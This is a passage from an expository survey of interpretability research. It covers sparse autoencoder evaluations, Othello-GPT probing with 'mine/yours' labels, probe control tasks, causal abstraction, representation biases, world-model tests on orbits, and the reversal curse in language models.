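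SAEs can also learn the wrong entries when all the features are straight directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct number of entries and level of sparsity. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variation. One of these, BatchTopK, which limits active entries per batch of inputs instead of per input, found 3 of the 3,200.

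When some directions were much more common than others, as researchers find in practice, TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the other designs 7 to 9 per cent, mostly the common ones. Curved manifolds may make SAEs less stable, but an SAE can reconstruct its input well with the wrong dictionary even when the linear representation hypothesis is exactly true.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

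Accurate reconstruction may not be enough to make an SAE's entries trustworthy, so another possible test is whether people can interpret them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) examined this test by training SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, after replacing some or all of the models' trained weights with random numbers. For a sample of entries, a language model wrote a description of what activated each one. The researchers then asked a model to use the description to judge whether marked words in new examples activated the entry.

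For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. In a control, the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a fresh random vector, and the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that much of the interpretable structure comes from the text. A random network still gives "August" the same starting vector each time, and its layers don't necessarily destroy that information. If h is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a random table of weights W gives another such sum:

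W(z₁a₁ + z₂a₂) = z₁(Wa₁) + z₂(Wa₂)

The SAE can then find the new directions. Experiments by Heap and colleagues on small random networks suggest that the nonlinear steps between such multiplications may even make the vectors easier to describe with a few entries.

But different kinds of text activated the entries in trained and random networks. In trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which is consistent with more abstract concepts. In random networks, most entries in every layer responded to only one word or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that an average interpretability score can't show that SAEs find something training produced. They also cite results that favour SAEs. Bricken and colleagues found that such scores separated trained from random one-layer networks, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted considerably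 more structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues themselves saw a larger gap between trained and random networks in the smaller Pythia models.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model unchanged and randomised part of the SAE. They used Gemma-2-2B, whose vectors have 2,304 numbers, and trained SAEs with 73,728 dictionary entries. In one version they fixed the dictionary entries at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder's templates at random values. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, they let the dictionary entries change but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting value at 0.8 or higher.

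The soft-frozen SAEs nearly matched the fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, which measures how well a single unit predicts a concept such as the topic of a news story. They did slightly better at editing one fact about a city without disturbing others, scoring 0.73 against 0.72. However, a soft-frozen entry can still learn a good deal. An entry with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a cosine of about 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to that starting value. Two random vectors would have a far lower cosine.

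The strictly frozen versions are therefore a better test, and some of their scores were clearly lower. In one comparison, fully trained SAEs explained 85 per cent of the variation in the vectors, while those with a frozen dictionary explained 58 per cent and those with a frozen encoder 60 per cent. Editing scores also fell, from about 0.73 to about 0.6.

Probing scores hardly changed. In one setting, the frozen dictionary scored 0.70, the same as full training, and the frozen encoder scored 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The probing test picks the best unit out of tens of thousands, so it can find one that matches a concept by chance. A high probing score is therefore poor evidence that training has found the network's own concepts, though reconstruction and editing tests do show a benefit from training. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers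 evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and suggest that a new design should have to beat these baselines by a wide margin.

Bhalla and colleagues offer a different defense of SAEs, arguing that many of the negative results come from expecting single entries to carry the meaning, when groups of entries preserve the geometry. This answers the objection that individual entries are hard to interpret, but not Heap and colleagues' objection that the structure may not come from training, because a random network can also have geometry.

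### Comparing rival shapes

SAEs describe every manifold in terms of directions. Researchers can instead propose several shapes and test which one fits the activations best. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for this, called supervised multi-dimensional scaling. Multi-dimensional scaling arranges points so that the distances between them match a given table. Each shape proposed for the months gives a different table. December is eleven steps from January on a line and one step away on a circle. If the months are unrelated clusters, December is as far from January as any other month is.

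Tiblias and colleagues applied their method to reasoning about time and found circles, lines and clusters for different concepts. They report that these shapes reflect the meaning of the concepts, stay stable across model families and sizes, and play an active part in the models' reasoning. They also found that the shapes change with context, which goes against the assumption that each concept has one fixed shape.

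A comparison like this makes the analyst's assumptions explicit and testable, because a circle can fit the data better than a line. But it only covers the shapes that someone thought to include. Some hypotheses also predict the same distances. For example, a continuous ring and seven separate states arranged in a ring predict identical distances between the seven days, so the analyst can't use those distances to tell them apart.

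## How can one tell the network's structure from the analyst's?

Researchers who ask whether a language model represents the months as a circle or a line don't know in advance what the model needs to represent about them. Board games are easier to study, because the rules determine what a player has to keep track of. One of the best-known examples is a network that learned Othello. The researchers who first examined it found an internal representation of the board but described it in the wrong terms, and most of their experiments could not have revealed the mistake.

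In Othello, two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move has to trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. To know which moves are legal, one has to know the current colour of many squares, which a list of past moves doesn't give directly.

### An internal board

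In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on such lists. It has eight layers and activation vectors of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four central squares are full from the start). The researchers gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board, and nothing in its input marks B4 as a neighbour of C4. After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, the move it ranked most likely was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

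Memorisation can't explain this. Li and colleagues also trained the model on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. It still made errors only 0.02 per cent of the time in games missing from its training data.

They then trained probes to classify every square as empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27 per cent for a network with random weights. A two-layer probe misclassified only 1.7 per cent at the seventh layer, compared with 26 per cent for the same kind of probe on a random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, and that the representation appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

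To test whether the model uses this board, they picked a square and adjusted the activation vector in small steps until the non-linear probe classified that square as a different colour. They repeated this at several layers, because later layers partly restored the original board. If the altered board had N legal moves, they compared those with the model's N most probable moves. Measured against the altered board, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 before the intervention to 0.12 after it. The method worked equally well on 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have learned its responses to those boards one by one, because they never occurred in training.

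The internal board thus comes close to meeting Harding's criteria of information, use and possible error. The mistake concerned the categories.

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, examined the same trained network with different labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was, and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe was now enough to recover which discs were whose.

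| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. If c is 1 for black and −1 for white, then

c = mt.

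Suppose the activation vector holds m and t along two directions. A linear probe can only use a weighted sum of them, so it classifies a disc as black when am + bt + k is positive, for some fixed a, b and k. Discs are black when m and t are both 1 or both −1, which requires a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0. Adding these gives k > 0. Discs are white when m and t differ, and the same reasoning then requires k < 0. Since k can't be both positive and negative, no linear probe can classify all four cases correctly.

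The linear probe for black and white can still recognise empty squares, because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. About 53 per cent of squares are empty in Li and colleagues' data. A probe that recognised all of these and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5 per cent of the time, close to the linear probe's accuracy.

A two-layer probe can approximate the product mt, so Li and colleagues' probe probably converted "mine" and "yours" into "black" and "white" itself. The comparison with a random network couldn't have detected this, because it showed only that the probe couldn't work out the whole board by itself. A probe too weak to do that may still be able to do the conversion.

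The interventions couldn't reveal it either, because on any one turn, changing a black disc to white is the same as changing "mine" to "yours" or the reverse, so both descriptions predict the same new moves. Nanda and colleagues used a simpler intervention, adding a fixed vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at every layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one. This result does bear on the question, because the same "mine" vector works on both players' turns, whereas a vector for "black" would have to reverse direction after every move. They also found attention heads that attend only to every other move, and so only to one player's moves at a time.

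The two sets of labels carry the same information to anyone who knows whose turn it is, but "mine" and "yours" allow a single rule for legal moves. A move is legal if a line runs from an empty square across one or more of your discs to one of mine. Labelling discs by colour requires one version of that rule for Black and another for White. The network's format builds in the assumption that the two sides play by the same rules, which is true of Othello. This is an ontological commitment in the sense of Davis and colleagues, and training produced it without anyone choosing it.

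Nanda and colleagues describe their predecessors' choice of labels as an example of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". The labels were black and white, the obvious categories for someone watching the game. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) has since applied new probing methods to several other language models trained on Othello. Researchers can also adapt such models to new tasks and observe how they behave, which is a separate test of what the models have learned.

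### The steps of a test

The Othello work suggests an order for testing any claim about what a network represents:

1. Choose a hypothesis about which variable the network tracks, and in which terms.
2. Train a probe for that variable, and restrict it so that it can't do much computation of its own.
3. Compare the result with a control that shows how well the probe could do without the hypothesis being true.
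4. Change the activation vectors so that the variable takes a different value.
5. Check that the network's behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts.

For the third step, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving the probe a second task with random answers. In their main example, the probe labels each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using vectors from an early language model called ELMo. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary has the same random label in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Grammar doesn't help with this, so the probe has to memorise each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

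| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Two-layer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two-layer, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large two-layer probe learns nonsense labels almost as well as grammatical ones, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make the word easier to identify.

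*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its method, which prompts the model for the answer, scored 74 per cent on random labels and 94 per cent on real ones. That made it the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The vectors may be partly responsible for success on random labels. If the vectors for different words are well separated, as one-hot codes are, even a linear probe can pick out an arbitrary group of words.

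Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends them for judging probes. A control is most informative when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activation vectors from a model's step-by-step reasoning would let the model recover the answer when copied into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning do this more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among vectors from the same position, which preserves that shortcut and removes everything else. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, the real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

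### A car on a curve

The fourth step, the intervention, also depends on an assumption about shape. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire in May 2026, illustrates this with a simulated car in a valley. Goodfire trained a network on random driving to predict the next picture from the current state and a command to accelerate left or right. The part of the network that processes images turns each picture into a vector of 64 numbers. The researchers plotted these vectors and found that the points formed a bent string, with neighbouring points representing neighbouring positions of the car.

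The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the string and moved a vector along it. The car in the predicted picture then moved smoothly over the hills. When they instead moved the vector in a straight line between two positions, the picture became garbled, and sometimes the car jumped to a distant place. Such jumps occur when the line crosses another part of the string. If the string were shaped like an S, a straight line from one end to the other would cross its middle.

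The pictures come out garbled because straight lines are the wrong shape for the network's representation of position. Someone who tried only straight lines, expecting a single number to lie along a single direction, might wrongly conclude that the network has no usable representation of position. The curve is also less of a guess here than it was for the days of the week, because the car can stop anywhere, and real pictures fill the space between any two points.

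The online demonstration is weaker evidence than it looks. According to its caption, each frame Goodfire displays is a blend of the 20 real frames whose vectors are nearest to the steered vector. The frame for a vector far from the string will therefore look blurred even if the rest of the network could handle that vector well.

Wurgaft and colleagues provide a better test by also working backward from outputs to activations, in experiments that include language models and a video model of a physical system. They took a natural sequence of outputs and searched for changes to the activations that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the curve formed by the activation vectors. Because the search targeted outputs, this match is evidence that the curve matters to how the network works and is not just a convenient summary of a plot.

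### Matching a network to an algorithm

Each of these experiments concerns one variable, such as the state of a square or the position of a car. Causal abstraction extends the idea to whole algorithms, whose variables depend on one another. On this account, a network implements an algorithm if one can match parts of the network to the algorithm's variables so that changing a part affects the network's output just as changing the matching variable affects the algorithm's output.

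In one task with four items, the answer is "yes" if both the first pair and the second pair match, or if neither does. One algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (L) and whether the second pair matches (R), then compares L and R. The input A, A, B, C makes L true and R false, so the answer is "no". The input D, E, F, F makes L false. Copying this value of L into the first calculation makes both variables false, so the answer becomes "yes".

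Researchers do the same with the network. They run it on both inputs, copy the part that supposedly holds L from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes to "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps that give the predicted result.

To find the part that holds L, they use a reversible function φ, called an alignment map, which rewrites an activation vector as a new list of the same length. Let b be the rewritten vector from the first run and s the one from the second. If L occupies the first k entries, the altered activation vector is

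h′ = φ⁻¹(s₁, …, s_k, b_{k+1}, …, b_n).

If φ leaves the vector unchanged, the test assumes that individual neurons hold the variables. If φ is a rotation, the test assumes that directions hold them, as in the linear representation hypothesis. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require either assumption, so φ could be any reversible function, however complicated.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test is uninformative when φ is unrestricted, because any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text, and that different inputs always produce different activation vectors. It also assumes that, at every layer, each possible output results from at least one vector, and that the network has enough parts, in a suitable order,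 to match the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, the theorem holds because an unlimited map can run the algorithm itself. Each input has its own vector, so the map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and supply a vector that makes the remaining layers give that answer. A network that answers calendar questions by addition would then match an algorithm that rotates a circle as perfectly as it matches one that adds.

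Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In a small network that had learned the four-item task, non-linear maps worked almost perfectly at every layer. Linear maps worked much less well at the third layer than at earlier ones, which on its own might suggest that the variables L and R are no longer there. Non-linear maps even scored over 80 per cent in networks with random weights, where guessing gives 50.

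The other task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Ben found a mango. Ben gave it to". The correct answer is "Ann", and the proposed algorithm has a variable for the order of the names. The researchers used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. A non-linear map matched this algorithm to models with random weights in 100 per cent of swaps, although they couldn't do the task. (One other algorithm, for the four-item task, never rose above chance with any map. The researchers put this down to their maps having too little capacity.)

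### Which maps should count?

An obvious response is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while a large non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis in this case, but they know of no formal argument to justify it. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

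*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the choice of maps as part of the larger question of which operations on a system can count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. It notes that researchers had found causal variables stored non-linearly in small recurrent networks, but not yet in a pretrained large language model. This gives some support to linear maps, although most of the searches used linear maps.

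Restricting probes to linear functions made it possible to tell which categories the Othello network used. Non-linear probes could decode the board accurately as either "black and white" or "mine and yours", so they couldn't distinguish the two hypotheses. Linear probes could decode it accurately only as "mine and yours".

Whether a representation counts as linear depends on which variable the analyst has in mind. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two bodies. The neuron represents distance non-linearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, the quantity used in Newton's law. A failed linear probe may therefore mean that the network lacks the information, that it stores the information in a more complicated way, or that the analyst probed for the wrong variable.

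Another reply is to require that a map work on new inputs. The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, and Sutter and colleagues compare this to an extreme form of overfitting. Their maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but accuracy was low when the training and test sentences shared no names. The requirement is reasonable because a map that depends on particular names does not capture a general variable for their order.

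Generalisation alone doesn't show that the structure is the network's, because a powerful map might learn to compare any two names by itself, and it would then work on new names whatever the network did. The random network is a useful control. If a map generalises equally well when the network's weights are random, the map must be supplying the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule, and recommend deciding case by case how much complexity to allow in exchange for accuracy.

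### Simple features take up more room

Even a sound test can confirm only the variables that someone thought to test. Researchers often choose what to test by looking at a plot of activation vectors, and such plots show some variables more prominently than others. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) showed this with networks that had to compute two things at once.

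In the simplest experiment, the input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. One output had to repeat a particular entry, which is easy. The other had to report whether the sum of four other entries was odd, which is hard because changing any one of the four reverses the answer. The remaining entries were noise. After training, the network gave both answers perfectly on new inputs. For both, its last step was a linear classification of the final hidden layer's activation vector.

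Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature nevertheless explained over 50 per cent of the variation in that layer's activation vectors, and the hard one only about 5 per cent. Variation grows with the square of distance, so the vectors for "odd" and "even" were only about a third as far apart as those for the easy feature's two values (√10 is about 3.2). The output can compensate with weights about three times as large. In a plot of the first two principal components, the vectors formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature, so someone who saw only the plot might conclude that the network computes only that feature.

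The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. There are also several ways to break a hard feature into intermediate steps, so it can take several forms, which spreads it over more directions. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

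The bias also affects comparisons between networks. One common method compares which pairs of inputs have similar vectors in each network. By this measure, a network trained on both features looked much like one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained only on the hard feature didn't look very similar to each other, although they all computed the same thing.

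The bias doesn't always favour simplicity. One type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, even though it learned colour faster, and some training settings slightly favoured the hard feature. How often a feature occurs in the data also affects how strongly a network represents it. The strength of a feature's representation is therefore not a reliable sign of how much or how little the network uses it. For example, Lepori and colleagues' grids of words were prominent in plots, but the models made little use of them.

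Lampinen and colleagues locate the bias in the conclusions that people draw from representations. They accept that the features really do differ, and that a smaller push is enough to reverse the network's answer about the hard one. They think studying representations can still be useful, because the features that stand out usually do affect behaviour. But they worry that an analyst may correctly identify every prominent category and still attribute a simpler view of the world to the network than the one it uses.

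Interventions don't solve this problem, because researchers choose what to intervene on with the same biased methods. A strong intervention can also override other mechanisms that normally contribute to the output. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full description of the network's behaviour and looking for what produces each part of it. In their experiment, this would quickly show that the easy feature can't account for the second output. This approach is much harder to apply to a language model, because nobody can list all of its behaviour.

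Even Othello-GPT is not fully explained. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the first one where their probes could read the whole board correctly. This became more common towards the end, when few squares are empty and simpler cues may be enough to find the legal moves. Yet changing the internal board still changed the predicted moves in these late positions, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The internal board can therefore determine the model's late moves, but the model may often find them another way.

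## What do a network's inferences show about how its knowledge is organised?

Researchers use probes and interventions to look for a variable inside a network. They can also study the inferences it makes, because a representation is partly a theory of reasoning, according to Davis and colleagues. Someone who uses INTERNIST's hierarchy and learns something about liver disease in general will expect it to hold for each particular liver disease. A lookup table for the calendar gives no reason to infer anything about one row from another. If researchers teach a network one new fact and observe what else changes, they get evidence about what the network groups together.

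### Teaching a network arbitrary labels

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a test called an inductive bias probe. Despite its name, it doesn't read activation vectors. The test starts from a proposed world model, which is a set of states and a rule φ that assigns each input to a state. In one example, a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions, and each input is a list of moves, each "left", "right" or "stay". "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2, so φ assigns them to the same state.

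The researchers first train a network to predict the next move in such lists. They then give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network, which means training it a little further, on 100 labelled lists. Finally, they record the labels it predicts for other lists, and repeat the procedure with 100 sets of labels. If m(x) is the predicted label for input x, the two scores are

respecting states = P(m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) = φ(x′))

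distinguishing states = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

A network that always predicts 0 gives any two lists the same label, so it scores 1 for respecting states and 1 − 1 = 0 for distinguishing them. A network that has learned every position's label also scores 1 for respecting states, but it scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for distinguishing them because two different positions share a random label half the time. Tossing a coin for each list scores 0.5 on both. If a network treats positions 2 and 3 as the same but is otherwise perfect, one of the ten pairs of positions always matches and the other nine match half the time. If all pairs are equally common, its score for distinguishing states falls to 1 − 5.5/10 = 0.45.

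Neither score counts correct answers, because the examples may not determine every state's label. The test shows only which situations a network treats as the same, so the scores also don't depend on how one describes the states. "Black and white" and "mine and yours" sort lists of Othello moves into the same groups, so this test couldn't have shown which terms Othello-GPT uses.

### Boards that allow the same moves

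Vafa and colleagues tested five types of network on the walker and on Othello. They rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would get. The table gives the results for a transformer and an LSTM (a kind of recurrent network). "Untrained" means the network learned only from the 100 labelled examples.

| Network | Walker: respecting | Walker: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
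|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The trained transformer's top choice of next move was always legal for the walker and was legal 99.9 per cent of the time in Othello. But on the random labels for Othello boards, it did no better than a transformer never trained on the game, and it was worse at distinguishing boards.

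Different Othello boards can allow the same legal moves, and the trained networks tended to group such boards together. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 for other pairs. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong but still had the right legal moves. This grouping is plausible because next-token training directly rewards a network only for getting the legal moves right.

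These results could still be consistent with linear probes reading Othello boards almost perfectly. A random label is an odd property for a board to have, and a network that represents each square along its own direction would more naturally learn rules such as "mostly my discs at the top". It would then give the same label to two boards that differ by one disc, which would lower its score for distinguishing boards even if it represented them perfectly.

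Vafa and colleagues' other tasks support this reading. When they fine-tuned networks to report whether a board had more black or more white discs, the transformer trained on Othello was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for the untrained one. The trained transformer had learned something about boards that transferred to a new task, despite its poor scores on random labels. The researchers argue that networks with better scores transfer better, but they report the correlations without their signs. The correlations are negative for all three transfer tasks when calculated from the published figures.

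### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of such a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. But the network didn't extrapolate according to this state. After fine-tuning, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

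The researchers also fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet. For our own solar system, they supplied 1 per cent of the true forces, and the remaining predictions were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, the method that gave Newton's law, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², in Lemos and colleagues' graph network. For the first sample of systems, the search returned

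F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂)

and it returned a different formula for each of four other samples. One of them, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), doesn't even contain the distance. A simple method that had access to the true state gave Newton's law for all five samples.

The formulas differed between samples, which is evidence that the network had no single law of gravity. The first formula alone is weaker evidence of how the network represented gravity, because a formula search always returns a formula, and if the network's predictions are bad, that formula describes their errors.

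The force test also depends on the planets' masses, which can't be inferred from the orbits because the simulation left out the planets' pull on other bodies. Vafa and colleagues made up for this by including two true force values from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. In the test on our solar system, they scaled the forces to remove the effect of mass. Another network, trained on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, also led to a false law, so the missing masses can't explain every failure.

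Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that part of the problem was how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The tokens' vectors started out random, so those of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of distant bins. Even after training, the best direction for reading position from these vectors reached an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues instead entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to past positions during training so that the network would learn to correct small errors.

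They then varied how many past positions the network could use. For a short time step Δt, Newton's mechanics gives the next position approximately as

**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) − (GM **r**(t)/r(t)³)Δt²

The last term is the effect of gravity. Two positions are therefore enough to predict the next one, but only by calculating something like the force. With 100 positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue it, as Kepler did. Linear probes found a corresponding difference:

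| Positions available | R² for force | R² for the ellipse's shape |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network that saw more past positions predicted orbits more accurately, so training on prediction alone does not favour Newton's quantities. Limiting the network to two positions builds in the assumption that the future depends only on the immediate past. This is a much weaker assumption than the ones Lemos and colleagues built into their graph network.

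But the reply doesn't show that the network would pass the original test. Liu and colleagues used linear probes, but no interventions or inductive bias probe. All their planets orbited a star of the same mass, so the force on a planet depended only on its current position. A network may compute that force to predict orbits without being able to use it for anything else.

### Facts as keys and values

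A language model has learned millions of facts about people and places, and no small set of states covers them. An influential account, which Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021, treats the MLP in each layer of a transformer as a store of keys and values. Leaving out offsets, the MLP computes

MLP(h) = Σ f(k_i · h) v_i

where each key k_i is a row of its first table of weights and each value v_i is a column of its second. If the running vector h matches a key for "Tom Cruise's mother", the layer adds a value that makes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" more likely as the answer. This is close to a lookup table, except that an input can partly match several keys.

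*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler version called associative memory, in which a single table of weights W stores all the pairs. Suppose Tom is the vector (1, 0) and his mother Mary is (0.6, 0.8), while Ann is (0, 1) and her mother Beth is (−0.8, 0.6). The table with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) turns Tom into Mary and Ann into Beth. But multiplying the same table by Mary's vector gives (−0.28, 0.96), which is closest to Ann, even though Mary's child is Tom.

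If the table's rows and columns are swapped, it maps Mary to (1, 0), which represents Tom. The table therefore contains the pairing in both directions, but getting from Mary to Tom requires the swap. A transformer's MLP never makes that swap when it applies its weights.

A network might also store a relation in a more general form than a list of pairs. Suppose one table of weights R and one offset b turned every person's vector into their mother's:

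mother ≈ R · person + b

In 2023, Evan Hernandez and colleagues estimated maps like this from a few examples of each relation. The maps closely approximated how a language model gets from subject to answer for some relations, but not for many others the model had also learned. Even where a map works, it can't contain all the information needed for the answer. Tom Cruise's name doesn't imply his mother's, so the map can produce her name only if earlier layers have already added that information to his vector.

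### The reversal curse

If a model stores facts as one-way entries, learning "A's mother is B" won't automatically enable it to name B's child. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this with facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 wordings of each fact, all with the name and the description in the same order, and then asked questions in both orders.

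| Order in training | Correct, same order (per cent) | Correct, reverse order (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

After being trained on sentences that put a name before its description, the model was prompted with the description and assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Adding other facts in both orders to the training data, to teach the general pattern, didn't help.

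Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It named their parents correctly 79 per cent of the time, but when given those parents and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33 per cent of the time. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, for example, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The researchers call this evidence tentative, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained. Some reversals are also harder than others for reasons unrelated to storage. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that exchanging A and B doesn't always give a valid inverse. The reverse of "mother of" is "child of", and a mother may have several children.

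GPT-4 had no difficulty making the inference when the forward fact was in its prompt, but it could not do so reliably from facts in its weights. The two cases involve different formats. A fact in the prompt has separate vectors for A and B, and attention can find either, while a fact in the weights may be available only through its key.

Other training methods can teach models to answer reversed questions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in hidden words anywhere in a sentence. On reversed questions about invented celebrities, BERT then scored 86.4 per cent and Gemma 3 4B scored 45.0 per cent, while models given ordinary next-token training scored near zero. When the researchers never hid the answers to the reversed questions during training, so that the models never had to predict them, both scores fell to zero.

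Coda-Forno and colleagues compared activation vectors from inside the MLPs to find out whether the successful models had a single record of each fact. The vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart. In Gemma, a linear probe couldn't tell whether a step between vectors led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. They conclude that the models probably store two entries. This is suggestive, but they took each vector just before the model produced its answer, which is B for the fact and A for its reverse. The vectors would differ there even if both answers came from a shared record.

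The transformer's design may be partly responsible. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2026) built a network with a different design that learned to reverse facts without reversed training data. They propose that a transformer represents a person in its lower layers when the person is the subject, and in its upper layers when the person is the answer. They think nothing in the design encourages these two representations to match, so the two directions of a fact don't become one piece of knowledge.

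### Missing knowledge or failed recall?

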